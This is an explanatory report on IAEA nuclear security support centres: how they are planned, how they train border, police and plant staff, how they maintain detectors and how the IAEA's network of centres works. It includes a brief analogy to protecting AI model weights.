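# Nuclear Security Support Centres and Centres of Excellence: Training Assistance and Its Use for AI Security

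## What are nuclear security support centres, and why do states want them?

A nuclear security support centre is a national centre that trains the people who protect nuclear and other radioactive material, maintains their equipment and gives them scientific advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, drafted the concept in 2007. Some of these centres are called "centres of excellence", a name that governments took up at the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of national leaders held between 2010 and 2016. The name describes what a centre aims to be and is not a rating that anyone awards.

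### The work and the people who do it

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts involving nuclear material, other radioactive substances or their facilities. The IAEA (2009) took this working definition from a group of advisers who met in December 2003. Nuclear security is distinct from nuclear safety, which deals with accidents.

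The definition covers much more than bomb material. Hospitals, factories and mines use radioactive sources, so even a state with no reactor has something to guard. A terrorist could combine a source with ordinary explosives to make a "dirty bomb". Sources also go missing fairly often. States reported 975 incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database in 2006–2009, according to the agency's account of its security plan for those years, though 176 of them had happened before that period. Material was lost or stolen in 229 of the incidents, and in about 63 percent of those no state had reported recovering it. Portable industrial gauges and radiography devices were especially easy to lose. The most serious case was an attempt in February 2006 to sell about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium. The true figures are probably higher, since the database includes only incidents that states noticed and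 chose to report.

Each state is responsible for its own nuclear security and divides the work among competent authorities, the government bodies with legal responsibility for some part of it, such as a nuclear regulator or a border agency. The IAEA's *Establishing a National Nuclear Security Support Centre* (2014) lists ten kinds of work that require trained people in any state with nuclear or radioactive activities. Guards and facility operators run the alarms and barriers at a site and protect material during transport. Regulators inspect the sites and punish breaches. Customs officers watch for smuggled material at borders, police respond to alarms and gather evidence, and laboratory staff identify what the police have seized. Technicians install and repair the equipment that all of them use. The list also includes computer security and the search for "orphan" sources, which are radioactive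 sources no longer under anyone's control.

### Why equipment is not enough

Foreign donors began supplying radiation detectors long before the first support centre opened. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that six American agencies spent about $86 million between fiscal years 1992 and 2001 to help some 30 countries stop nuclear smuggling. Most of those countries were in the former Soviet Union and Central and Eastern Europe.

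What happened to the equipment afterwards was often unclear. The GAO testified in March 2006 that some detectors were poorly maintained, some border officials were corrupt, and some border sites lacked the infrastructure to support the machines. A companion GAO report that month found that the State Department kept no master list of US-funded detectors abroad, so American programme managers could not accurately judge whether the equipment worked or was used as intended. Training addresses only some of these problems, since a course can teach technicians to calibrate detectors but will not by itself stop officers from taking bribes.

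States buy most security equipment from private vendors, whose contracts cover repair and calibration only for a limited warranty period. After that, the state must either pay for further service or have people who can do the work. For example, a radiation portal monitor, the fixed detector that vehicles pass at a border crossing, needs regular calibration, spare parts and software repairs. Officers must also know how to respond to its alarm, because harmless cargo can also set it off.

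For this reason, the IAEA's *Building Capacity for Nuclear Security* (2018) defines "capacity" as both competence (knowledge, skills and attitude) and capability (resources, authority, procedures and equipment). For example, a detector that nobody can operate adds capability but no competence.

Peru is a small example of equipment and training combined. Before a summit of business leaders in Lima in November 2008, the IAEA supplied the country with 30 personal radiation detectors and three devices for identifying radioactive isotopes, and it trained Peruvian staff. The Peruvian authorities then held nine training events without outside help. A support centre is supposed to make that ability permanent, although sustaining it through ten years of routine border work is harder than achieving it for a single well-funded event.

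### The three functions of a centre

The IAEA's *Establishing and Operating a National Nuclear Security Support Centre* (2020), its current guide, gives a centre three core functions.

- **Training**, which the IAEA calls human resource development. The centre runs a national training programme and tries to close the gap between what individual workers can do and what their jobs demand.
- **Technical support.** The centre looks after equipment through its whole life, from choosing and testing it to calibration, repair and replacement. Most of this work falls in the years after the warranty has expired.
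- **Scientific support.** The centre supplies expert advice, analysis, and research and development. When customs officers stop a suspicious shipment, for instance, its scientists can interpret the radiation readings and say what the material is.

Technical support follows established procedures, as when a technician uses the manual to recalibrate a portal monitor. Scientists are needed for problems that no existing procedure covers and that require specialised analysis.

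Most centres put training first, and in 2014 the IAEA advised states to develop it before the other two functions. It also noted that operators usually maintain the security systems at nuclear plants, so a centre's technicians mainly serve others, such as border agencies.

States want a nuclear security support centre partly for legal reasons. The 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty in this field, calls on each party to have a competent authority with adequate powers, competence, money and staff. States also want to be independent of donors. The IAEA described the purpose of the concept as passing "ownership" of security knowledge to the state. It saw a pool of local instructors as the way to do this, because courses can then continue after the foreign experts leave.

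States can also have commercial and political motives for supporting these centres. Constantin, Newman and Isaacs (2017), in *Nuclear Security Centers of Excellence in Asia*, point out that a country that exports a strong security culture may also sell more reactors. South Korea had a commercial interest of this kind, having won a contract for four power reactors in the United Arab Emirates in December 2009. Choe (2015), writing from inside South Korea's centre in *International Relations and HRD Activities*, says the main factor in its creation was the country's new position as a reactor supplier and the responsibility that came with it. Donors have interests as well. According to Alan Heyes (2012), in *An Assessment of the Nuclear Security Centers of Excellence*, American officials valued the centres as neutral places to run projects that served American priorities.

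According to the IAEA's *Understanding Nuclear Security Support Centres (NSSCs) in Five Questions*, the case for building a centre depends on whether a state has significant gaps in training and support, and enough money and backing to fill them.

### From a 2007 draft to a 2020 guide

The IAEA began work on the centres before the 2010 summit, where accounts of them often begin. Its governing board approved a security plan for 2006–2009 in September 2005. Requests from states for help with training and technical support rose, and in 2007 the agency drafted the support centre concept and began testing it in pilot centres. By the end of 2009 it had helped seven states, all of them developing countries except Greece. Centres were running in Ghana, Greece and Pakistan, and others were being developed in Colombia, Malaysia, Morocco and Tanzania.

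The first Nuclear Security Summit met in Washington on 12 and 13 April 2010. Forty-seven countries attended, endorsed the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and between them made more than 60 national pledges. The White House's *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) records those that concern centres and training:

- China announced that it would cooperate on a centre of excellence.
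- Japan was launching a regional support centre.
- India announced a nuclear energy centre with a security component.
- Italy was setting up a school in Trieste to train nuclear personnel from developing countries.
- Kazakhstan was considering an international training centre.

Sources disagree about when South Korea committed to a centre. Choe writes that President Lee Myung-bak did so at the April summit, but the White House list includes only South Korea's pledges to host the next summit and one other meeting. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012), which checked the pledges two years later, dates the announcement to September 2010, and Constantin and colleagues also put it six months after the summit. The later date has better support, but most of the national statements from the summit never became public, so Lee may have said something in April that the list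 left out.

Some of the pledges were easy to keep because of their wording. Cann and colleagues judged that states had carried out about 80 percent of all the summit commitments by early 2012, and they listed China and India among those that had completed pledges on new centres and training. At that point, construction of China's centre in Beijing had not begun, and India's centre was still being built. China had promised to announce cooperation and had since signed an agreement with the United States. Japan moved fastest and launched its centre in December 2010. South Korea's opened in February 2014.

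Because so many centres were planned, the IAEA brought them together in a network in February 2012. In 2014 it published a revised version of the 2007 draft as the first official guide for states that wanted a centre. The IAEA and the network's members later found shortcomings in the guide through experience and rewrote it, and the new version replaced the 2014 text in June 2020. The new version has a full chapter on whether a state needs a centre at all, and it treats deciding against one as a reasonable outcome.

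### Five kinds of centre, and a quarrel with the name

By 2012 the phrase "centre of excellence" covered institutions with little in common. Heyes, who had run Britain's programme for securing dangerous material abroad from 2001 to 2008, studied them for King's College London. He drew on interviews with dozens of officials and specialists from about 20 governments, international bodies and the nuclear industry, and sorted the centres by their main activity.

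| Group | Main activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Technical and scientific training, especially the use and upkeep of equipment | Pakistan's Nuclear Security Training Centre |
| B | Education that gives a broad view of nuclear security | Italy's International School on Nuclear Security |
| C | Wider programmes in which nuclear security is one subject among several | Gulf Nuclear Energy Infrastructure Institute |
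| D | Nuclear research and development, or commercial aims | India's Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership |
| E | Raising awareness in the nuclear industry and beyond | World Institute for Nuclear Security |

Most centres fell into Group A, including all the IAEA's support centres and the new ones in China, Japan and South Korea. They taught plant personnel, border officials and emergency crews, and kept laboratories where trainees could handle the equipment. Some were already useful to other countries. Tanzania's centre, for example, was offering to maintain equipment for neighbouring countries, which reduced their need for centres of their own. Group C centres could draw on lessons from nuclear safety or from chemical and biological security, but Heyes warned that they might give nuclear security lower priority when money ran short. India's centre fell into Group D because it mainly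 did reactor research, with security studies in one of five planned schools.

The grouping matters when judging the centres, because a school that holds a course for foreign students and a centre that repairs border detectors need different measures of success. The grouping also shows how much the summit label concealed. In Heyes's view, the IAEA's work in countries such as Ghana, Morocco and Tanzania had received far less attention than it deserved before, during and after the summit.

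Heyes objected to the word "excellence". He argued that an institution earns that description when its scientific and technical peers recognise a long record of good work, as they do for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The new centres had no such record, and several did not yet exist. They might "aspire to excellence", but claiming it from the first day was "nothing more than a political sound bite". Britain, for example, had announced a nuclear centre of excellence in 2009, but the plan collapsed after a change of government in 2010.

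The objection is to the label. Heyes had separate worries about the quality of the training, but he was not against the centres. His model for a good one was close to the IAEA's support centre, plus firm ties to universities so that future nuclear engineers would learn about security as students.

### Why the model now comes up for AI

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer obtains through long and costly computation. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for that computation, and can use it out of reach of the developer's safeguards and monitoring. The theft may go unnoticed because the original file stays where it was. Proposals that every state should secure the weights held on its territory must therefore settle who would do the work, a question the nuclear field faced earlier. Rules and donated secure hardware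 protect the weights only if someone can configure the systems, watch them and respond to intrusions. Rich states and large companies can compete for people with those skills, but poorer states often cannot. A national centre that trains local staff with foreign help is one possible answer.

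## How is a centre planned, and how does it train people?

Most of the work the IAEA recommends in its 2020 guide comes before anyone designs a building. A state checks that it has the legal basis to judge its own needs, finds out what its agencies lack, compares several kinds of centre and then decides whether to have one, before turning to courses, laboratories and staff. The IAEA based this sequence on the experience of states that already ran centres, and other states may adapt it.

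A state that decides in haste to set up a centre may commit scarce money and skilled people to an institution it does not need. Events such as a first nuclear power programme, wider use of radioactive sources, a change in the law or a new threat can lead a state to consider a centre, but none of them shows by itself that a centre is the right response.

### Two conditions that come first

Before a state considers a centre, the IAEA advises it to define the security duties of every competent authority and every licensed user of radioactive material, usually in law, and to have a national coordinating body in which all of these organisations meet. Without both, a state will find it difficult to tell whether it needs a centre.

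Training plans depend on law because nobody can measure a training gap until someone has defined each job. If no law says whether police or border guards respond to a radiation alarm at a crossing, both may ask for the same course, or neither may. The coordinating body matters because a single agency rarely knows what equipment the others own. One agency may want to buy a laboratory instrument that another already has and seldom uses.

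A centre cannot create these conditions itself. Training does not give a customs officer the legal power to hold a suspicious cargo, and a training institute has little influence over ministries that refuse to share information. Any plan to copy the model for AI security would have to meet the same two conditions.

### From a list of gaps to a decision

Once the conditions are in place, the coordinating body reviews the whole national system for gaps and overlaps in training, technical support and scientific support. Many states can start from their existing Integrated Nuclear Security Support Plan, a list of improvements that a state draws up with the IAEA. This first review is general. Agencies examine their own needs in detail only if the gaps look large enough to justify a centre.

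If they do, one agency takes the lead and identifies the "stakeholders", meaning the organisations that would use the centre or contribute to it. Each fills in a worksheet from the guide's first appendix. The worksheet begins with 13 open questions about the organisation's role, equipment, training rooms and unmet needs, followed by a long series of yes-or-no questions. These cover, for example, whether the organisation has analysed the tasks of each job, evaluates people after their training, sets money aside each year for maintenance, and has an inventory of spare parts that is at least 95 percent accurate.

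A weakness of the worksheets is that agencies assess themselves and may gain staff and equipment by reporting large gaps. An IAEA expert mission can help with the analysis, but only if the state asks for one.

The lead agency combines the answers in a draft feasibility report. If the coordinating body agrees that the deficiencies are significant, it considers what form a centre could take. States have used three institutional models:

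- **A new institution**, with its own building, staff, programmes and budget.
- **A refurbished existing institution**, or several of them, where the state improves the buildings and adds to courses or services that already run.
- **A "virtual" centre**, which is an arrangement for coordinating what the agencies already do, without significant new building.

The state must also choose a parent organisation, such as the regulator or a research institute, and decide which functions the centre will perform and which parts of nuclear security it will cover.

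A cost–benefit analysis then compares a few candidates. The costs cover the whole life of the centre: construction, operation, maintenance, staff, training and later upgrades. Analysts often convert the benefits into money to compare them with the costs, but some benefits, such as a stronger security culture, are hard to price. The IAEA suggests considering these anyway, and repeating the analysis once the centre is running to check whether it has produced the expected benefits.

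The coordinating body uses the completed report to decide whether to build a centre. The IAEA gives three sound reasons not to build one: the review found no significant gaps, it found only minor gaps that the state can close by other means, or the costs outweigh the benefits. If the state declines, the report records why. A state may also learn during the study that a neighbour has a centre with spare capacity and is willing to share it. A government that has already publicly promised a centre may find these outcomes hard to accept, which is a good reason to do the study first.

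### The Republic of Centralia

The guide's template for a feasibility report is blank. *Workshop on Establishing and Operating a National Nuclear Security Support Centre* (Conner, 2023) contains a completed one for a fictional country, the Republic of Centralia. James Conner wrote the document at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States for IAEA workshops. The IAEA names a J. Conner among the four officers responsible for the 2020 guide, so the example probably shows how one of the guide's editors understands the method.

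Centralia has a nuclear power plant with two reactors, a research reactor, and many hospitals and factories that use radioactive sources. Its agencies developed their security measures separately over several decades. A 2012 law gave each agency defined duties and created a national committee on nuclear security, so the country meets both conditions. Smugglers operate along its remote land border, and a terrorist group active in the region has threatened on social media to attack cities with a dirty bomb.

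Eleven organisations complete the worksheet. Their answers show a country with plenty of rooms and a fair amount of equipment:

- **The regulator** trains its own inspectors methodically, but has too little money, staff and equipment to train others.
- **The border guards** have an academy with four classrooms and an auditorium, and they look after their detectors well. They have no systematic way of designing courses or developing instructors.
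- **The police** own handheld detectors but have no programme of preventive maintenance.
- **The power plant** has a good training centre, but little experience of force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacker tests the guards. A contractor does all the maintenance on its security systems.
- **The nuclear research agency** has a lecture hall for 200 people and knows how to test security systems, but it is short of staff and funds.
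- **The technical university** owns high-precision instruments for nuclear forensics. It needs training in how to keep seized material usable as evidence in court.

Centralia lacks instructors, money for teaching outsiders, and practice in working together. The police, border guards, coast guard and customs also report high turnover, because their rules require staff to rotate between posts. A centre could train the replacements, but it would have to do so indefinitely, since none of the proposals changes the rotation rules.

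Conner compares five options. In the fifth, the interior ministry would run the centre through the border guards and police.

| Option | Functions | Cost | Benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulator alone | Training, scientific support | Low at first | Low | Does not train front-line officers or maintain detectors |
| 2. Research agency alone | Training, scientific support | Medium to high | Medium | Front-line needs remain; some costly equipment could duplicate what the country has |
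| 3. Border guards alone | Training, technical support | Low at first | Low | Nothing for the power plant and other licensed sites; no scientific support |
| 4. Several agencies, led by the regulator | All three | Medium | High | Needs close coordination and a new way to share costs |
| 5. Interior ministry | Training, technical support | Medium | Low to medium | Same gaps as option 3 |

The committee recommends option 4, and the country's National Security Advisor approves it. The regulator will convert unused offices into training rooms and hire instructors. The border guards, police, university and research agency will lend experts and run activities in their own fields. Because the agencies will share what they have, the centre will need little new equipment. The next steps are to form a subcommittee to coordinate the centre and to draw up written agreements on who does what and who pays.

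The choice is sensible, but the reasoning behind it is weak. The committee rates costs and benefits only as "low", "medium" or "high". Benefit depends mostly on how many organisations an option would serve, so the broadest option was always likely to win. All five options are centres, because the committee had concluded in the first half of the report that a centre could effectively close the gaps. A useful sixth option would have been to pay the power plant's training centre to teach the other agencies. The committee also set out to stay within available resources, yet every option requires additional funding, and the committee concedes that Centralia may need help from foreign donors.

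Centralia is also much better equipped than many of the states that might want a centre. A country whose only radioactive material is in hospitals and factories has different needs. At an IAEA workshop in Vienna, 33 participants from 26 countries used a hypothetical scenario to discuss centres that support the security of radioactive sources. They found that many centres already helped regulators, customs officers and police, but agreed that more work was needed on how to help the hospitals and companies that hold the sources.

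### Turning the decision into an organisation

Once a state has decided to set up a centre, the IAEA recommends that it develop a strategy before a construction plan. The planners write down the centre's mission, then work out whom it will serve, which organisation will fund it, how it will do its work and what its staff need to learn. They also check whether the budget is enough to meet users' needs. Detailed planning sometimes shows that the model chosen earlier will not work, and the state should then change it.

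A centre's organisational structure depends on its model. The guide's sample chart for a centre under one roof has divisions for the core functions and for administration. A decentralised centre like Centralia's has no such hierarchy, so the state draws up a matrix of each member organisation's roles, expertise and capabilities. An expensive new building needs a qualified project manager and strict control of risks and changes, while a virtual centre can be set up with less project management.

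The guide ends with a checklist of 48 statements that a working centre can use to assess itself, 16 of which concern the feasibility study. Most describe things that the state or the centre should have done, such as writing a training plan or setting up a programme for instructors, and only a few cover results. A centre could therefore satisfy most of the list without knowing whether its courses had improved anyone's work.

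### The systematic approach to training

The IAEA's method for designing courses is the systematic approach to training, which derives a course from the tasks of a job. Its five phases are analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. The nuclear industry had used it to train power plant staff long before the first support centre opened.

The method protects against teaching too little or too much. *Utilizing Job/Task Analysis to Establish Content Validity* (Nay, 1988) describes excessive training at American nuclear laboratories in the 1980s. Inspectors had found that the guards needed more and better training, and most of the contractors who ran the sites felt safer giving them too much than too little. The extra training kept guards away from their posts.

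One example of how the method works is the alarm station operator, who sits in a control room, watches the signals from a site's sensors and cameras, and directs the guards. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants and approves each plant's plan for training its security staff. The NRC's *Training and Qualification of Security Personnel at Nuclear Power Reactor Facilities* (2021) describes an acceptable way to write such a plan and uses the same five phases.

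**Analysis.** The trainers first ask whether training is the right remedy. If operators miss real alarms because faulty sensors produce hundreds of false ones, the site needs better sensors. If training would help, the trainers use existing job data and interviews with experienced operators to list the tasks. For an alarm station, the list would include judging the cause of an alarm, using cameras and radios, sending guards to the right place, and keeping the system running after a component fails. They rate each task and put those that are both difficult and important into the course. Staff can learn the less critical tasks on the job or from reading.

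Suppose that judging an alarm from the perimeter fence scores high on both counts. The trainers then work out what a good operator needs to decide and what information each decision requires. The operator might first identify the sensor, then select the camera that covers it, tell an animal from an intruder, and alert the guards.

A national centre also needs to know how many people hold the job. The IAEA supplies forms on which each organisation enters its current number of staff, the number it expects in five years and the number of newcomers it must train each year. A country that needs two new operators a year may do better to train them abroad than to build its own course.

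In the design phase, the trainers turn each task into a learning objective, a written statement of what the trainee must do, under what conditions and how well. For the fence alarm, the objective might require the trainee to find the cause of a simulated alarm on camera and report it correctly to the guards within a set time. The trainers write the tests before any lessons, so that the tests measure what the job requires rather than what the instructor happened to cover. They also decide where to hold the training and what trainees must know when they arrive.

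During course development, instructors prepare lesson plans, exercises and visual aids, reusing existing material where they can. Specialists check the content for technical errors. A small group of trainees then tries out the course, and the instructors revise it.

**Implementation.** The centre selects and prepares its instructors, confirms that the rooms and equipment are available, and holds the course. A state can also use courses written by others, such as the IAEA's *Central Alarm Station Design and Operation*, a five-day course at the agency's own training centre for people who design or run alarm stations. It covers the operator's duties, the relevant standards and computer security, and participants practise in a demonstration alarm station. They must already have taken an introduction to the IAEA's security publications and a course on physical protection.

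Trainees cannot learn the layout and procedures of a particular site in five days in a demonstration room, so they also need on-the-job training afterwards. In the United States, alarm station operators with duties in the site's emergency security plan must complete at least 40 hours of on-the-job training. In the four steps the NRC describes for each duty, the instructor introduces the task, demonstrates it, has the trainee practise it, and records when the trainee has done it successfully. A security supervisor must confirm the result. The plant may not give anyone a security duty until that person has met all the requirements of the plant's training plan.

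The evaluation phase has two parts, which can produce different results. Trainers test whether trainees have learned the task, and later check whether they perform it well at work.

The NRC requires different levels of proof for different tasks in the test. For some, the trainee must carry out the real activity under supervision every year, with no substitute. For others, the trainee may perform the task, simulate it under realistic conditions or explain it to an examiner. A plant should use the preferred method for each task unless this would endanger staff or disrupt operations, and it should document any exception. Operators must requalify every year because people lose skills they do not use. An operator may handle false alarms daily but never see a real intruder, so the skills that need the most attention are those that operators rarely use but must get right in an emergency.

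The later check uses the operator's record at work, incidents and changes to the plant. If people who passed the course still misjudge fence alarms, the trainers look for the fault and revise the course. A new camera system is also a reason to revise it, even if nobody has made a mistake. Under the NRC's *Security Training* (2025), outside inspectors also assess whether security staff have the knowledge and skills that the plant's approved plan requires.

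The IAEA considers analysis and evaluation the phases that can improve performance most. They are also the hardest for a national centre to carry out. An American plant trains its own staff under a plan that forms part of its licence, so it can track how operators perform in the control room after training. People who attend a national centre return to employers it does not control. Unless those employers share their records, the centre cannot tell whether the people who passed its test do the job well. A regulator can help by making the systematic approach compulsory for licensed sites, as the IAEA suggests.

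One of the problems in Centralia is that the regulator, the coast guard and the power plant already use the method, but the border guards, the police and the research agency do not. If the regulator led, an organisation that knows the method would at least be in charge of the courses.

### Training of trainers

Training of trainers is the usual way to build a pool of local instructors. As the IAEA describes it, an organisation selects one person, who attends classes on both the technical subject and teaching methods and then returns to train colleagues. This costs less than sending everyone on an outside course and helps keep the teaching consistent.

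The IAEA wants states to train people who can write courses, as well as local instructors, because threats and equipment change. An instructor who can only repeat a donor's slides will be teaching an outdated course within a few years. For this reason, the guide's template for a training plan includes the qualifications instructors need, their further training and regular assessment of their teaching.

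Training trainers is also vulnerable to staff turnover. Suppose a donor trains ten instructors, and each of them teaches 20 officers a year. If a quarter of the instructors leave each year and nobody replaces them, about four will remain after three years, and the number of officers trained each year will have fallen from 200 to about 80. Some of the officers they taught will also have left. A centre therefore needs a permanent programme for training instructors, not a single gift from a donor. In Centralia, the border guards and the police are exposed to this problem because they have high turnover and no structured programme for developing instructors.

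### Mock facilities and laboratories

Security staff need to practise with real equipment, but a working border crossing or reactor is a poor place to make mistakes. Many centres therefore build mock-ups of places such as gates, ports and inspection stations, where trainees can search vehicles or respond to alarms without delaying anyone. The centre in Beijing later built such mock-ups on a large scale.

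A training replica is useful only if it resembles the trainee's workplace. American rules require plants to simulate the specific conditions of the job as closely as practicable. A national centre that serves many sites can offer only a typical fence or alarm station, so its trainees still need practice at their own sites. Computer-based courses and simulators cost less and disrupt work less, although the IAEA cautions that they do not suit every topic.

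Some skills also belong to groups rather than individuals. An alarm operator may do everything correctly, but the response can still fail if the police do not know which gate to use. States test these group skills through tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined event to find gaps in their plans, and field exercises, in which people and vehicles actually move. Centralia has a national response plan, but its agencies have hardly ever rehearsed it together.

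The IAEA is firm that a centre should first analyse its needs, then choose its courses and services, and only then decide what equipment to buy. Its member states have found that starting with a ready-made list of laboratory equipment is neither effective nor sustainable. A state that buys the equipment first must find users for it afterwards, while already paying to calibrate and repair it. Donors may still be tempted to start with equipment, because it is easier to deliver and count than competent staff.

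Planners should show particular restraint with research laboratories. States can already buy most of the security equipment they need, so a large programme to develop new devices may be unnecessary. It is also hard to judge whether such a programme has made a country more secure.

### Keeping equipment in working order

A centre that offers technical support first lists the security equipment that agencies own. It then decides which items to look after, considering the owners' wishes, the technical difficulty and the cost. Some equipment may be better left to its owner or a contractor.

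The guide's template for a technical support plan shows how much work this involves. The officers who use a radiation portal monitor at a border crossing might clean it and report visible faults, while technicians calibrate and repair it. To keep spare parts in stock, the technicians must know who still makes each part, what it costs and how long delivery takes. They must also record the monitor's components and settings so that it works as designed after a repair.

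Technicians test a detector with a check source, a small radioactive sample of known type and strength. Check sources need licences, secure storage and eventually safe disposal. A centre that maintains radiation detectors therefore holds radioactive material itself and has small security duties of its own.

All of this needs money every year, and the IAEA wants the plan to include a maintenance budget based on past spending and realistic forecasts. Doing more of the work locally can reduce costs. Centralia's power plant hopes to save money by taking over preventive maintenance from its contractor once warranties have expired. Centralia's police could learn from the border guards, who already run a mature maintenance programme. Real centres exchange this kind of knowledge across borders. The IAEA reports that experts from Egypt's support centre visited Ukraine's State Border Guard Service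 to learn how it had set up a programme for maintaining radiation detectors.

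## What does the IAEA's network of centres give its poorer members?

Egypt and Ukraine belong to the International Network for Nuclear Security Training and Support Centres, or NSSC Network, which the IAEA coordinates. Membership gives a state access to other centres' experience, planning tools and a yearly meeting. The IAEA's *International Network for Nuclear Security Training and Support Centres* lists the network's aims as sharing information, identifying good practices and helping states cooperate. These aims do not include accrediting centres or paying their running costs. Poorer states may gain more from the IAEA's own training programme, which is also open to states outside the network. That programme depends heavily on voluntary contributions, and donors decide how most of the money may be used.

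### Growth since 2012

In July 2011 the IAEA held a meeting in Vienna to explain the support centre concept, and the participants agreed that a network would be useful. States founded it at a second meeting, which ended on 2 February 2012. According to the IAEA's *International Network for Nuclear Security Training and Support Centres Marks 10 Years* (2022), 29 countries supported the launch. *A New Horizon for the NSSC Network*, by Aleksejus Livsic of Lithuania's centre and Inamul Haq, who later chaired the network, puts membership at only 20 in 2012. The figures may differ because some states backed the idea before formally joining.

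The network had 49 members by the end of 2015, 61 by late 2019 and 66 by July 2022. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025), which covers events in 2024, reports 71 member states. Ten organisations take part as observers, including INTERPOL, the international police organisation.

Any IAEA member state may apply to join the network, even if it has no centre and does not plan one. Some members want only to learn how others do the work. Botswana joined in 2022 and Zambia in 2023, though neither had a representative at the meeting that welcomed it.

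Richer states do not dominate the network's leadership. In July 2022 its chair came from Pakistan, and the chairs of its three working groups came from Egypt, Thailand and Chile. Beth Kaboro, a nuclear security officer from Kenya, became vice chair that month.

Six regional and sub-regional groups meet separately. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the Asian group met in South Korea and the Southeast Asian group in Bangkok, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). The group for Arab states in Asia met in Vienna, and the African group met at the IAEA's training centre outside Vienna.

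### What members do together

The network's main event is its annual meeting. *The Chair's Report on the 2023 Annual Meeting* (IAEA, 2023) describes a five-day meeting in Pattaya, Thailand, attended by 73 people from 42 states. They visited the port of Laem Chabang, where Thai customs officers check containers for radiation, and saw its portal monitor and alarm station. They also divided into the network's three working groups, on coordination, good practices, and information and outreach. Each group wrote a work plan for the coming year.

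Between meetings, members can use four online tools that the network introduced between 2016 and 2020:

- a calendar of courses and other events that the centres hold
- a database of what each centre does and what help it wants
- a newsletter, with a version for the public
- a library of case studies and lessons learned.

A state with no course of its own can use the calendar to look for one in a neighbouring country.

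The network also teaches states how to plan a centre. Its members helped turn the IAEA's 2020 guide into a workshop, and Egypt hosted the first one in May 2022 for 25 people from 16 African countries. The participants practised analysing staff and training needs using a hypothetical case. The European Union paid for translations of the guide. In January 2023 the IAEA held a course for people who would teach the workshop.

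*The Chair's Report on the 2022 Annual Meeting* (IAEA, 2022) lists the subjects on which members most wanted help, including project management, the systematic approach to training, repairing and replacing equipment, and sustaining a security system over time. The 2020 guide covers most of these subjects, so members evidently needed more than a written manual. In response, the network's leaders planned further training on them.

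Some of the help comes as software. At the Pattaya meeting, IAEA staff presented a phone application called TRACE, which helps officers judge whether a radiation alarm triggered by cargo has an innocent cause. It had nearly 7,000 active users by the end of 2024. The IAEA expects it to shorten training for new operators, which would help border agencies that rotate their staff every few years.

The network was badly organised at first. Livsic and Haq describe working groups whose plans sometimes duplicated or contradicted each other, and annual meetings with randomly chosen themes and no follow-up. The members began drafting terms of reference in 2012 but didn't agree on them until 2015. They also changed the purpose of one working group, apparently to attract more members, which left the groups confused about who did what.

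In 2016 the network met in Islamabad, its first annual meeting outside Vienna, and adopted a programme of reform. The programme led to the online tools, the new guide and an effort to form more regional groups, since only the Asian one was meeting regularly at the time. Livsic and Haq had noted that members did little together between meetings in the early years, and Kaboro made a similar complaint in 2023, even after the reforms. She said members were active at the annual meeting but became less involved as the year went on.

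Activity between meetings matters most to poorer members. A well-staffed centre can use the contacts it makes at a week-long meeting to arrange exchanges by itself. If a small regulator sends one official, who returns to a full workload, the benefit may end with the meeting. In January 2025 the network's leaders planned workshops, training courses and technical exchanges up to 2028, which should give members more to do between meetings.

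### Members and working centres

Some of the network's 71 members have no centre and do not want one, others are still planning one, and Thailand has two. The number of members therefore does not show how many centres there are. The IAEA reports the number of members each year, but not the number of operating centres. The network's database records whether each centre is operational, but it is on an IAEA portal for registered users.

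Even that database relies on centres' own reports. Members rate their experience in each function on a questionnaire, and the network uses the answers to match states that want help with states that can give it. In an earlier attempt, between 2012 and 2015, the working groups surveyed the centres on paper and set up a web page for each one. According to Livsic and Haq, the centres differed so much that the questions did not fit them, and the result was "insufficient, inaccurate, and misleading data". Many members stopped answering. The new questionnaire is better structured, but centres can still overrate themselves.

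A centre that wants an outside assessment can seek one elsewhere. Thailand's Office of Atoms for Peace, the national regulator and one of the two Thai centres, obtained certification under ISO 29993, an international standard for training providers. The standard covers how an organisation plans and delivers its teaching, but not whether customs officers find more smuggled material after the training.

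The IAEA also signs agreements with Collaborating Centres, institutions that help it with research and training. It signed new ones with Brazil and Jordan in 2024. Such an agreement shows that the IAEA considers the institution a useful partner in certain subjects. This is some evidence of competence, but it is not a rating of a national support centre.

### The IAEA's own centre at Seibersdorf

In October 2023 the IAEA opened its Nuclear Security Training and Demonstration Centre at its laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. The agency had compared its member states' needs with the abilities of national centres in different regions, and designed the new centre to offer courses that few national institutions could. Trainees handle detectors, alarm systems and computer security equipment. Some courses cover rarer subjects, such as collecting evidence at a crime scene contaminated with radioactive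 material, while others cover everyday work, such as maintaining handheld detectors or protecting the radioactive sources that hospitals use to treat cancer.

At the end of 2024 the centre offered 28 courses and workshops. It held 50 events that year for more than 700 participants and experts, and 46 events for a similar number in the year to June 2025. By September 2025 the IAEA (2025) had counted more than 70 training events and over 1,000 participants since the centre opened. In October 2025 Okeke told a United Nations committee that the trainees had come from 114 countries and that 17 donors supported the centre (*IAEA Statement*, 2025).

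These figures imply classes of about 14 people, a sensible size for practical work, and an average of about nine trainees per country in two years. Nine people could form the core of a country's teaching staff but are too few to guard its borders, so the benefit to the country depends largely on whether they teach others when they return.

The IAEA tries to encourage this by training instructors. Four of the 28 courses at Seibersdorf are for future instructors, and seven of the eight such courses the IAEA held in 2024 took place there. In December 2024 it also taught instructors in Islamabad how adults learn and how to present a course. Instructors from poorer states may still find it hard to repeat a course at home if it depends on Seibersdorf equipment that their country does not own. The IAEA gave detection equipment to six states in 2024 and trained people from those states at Seibersdorf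 to use it.

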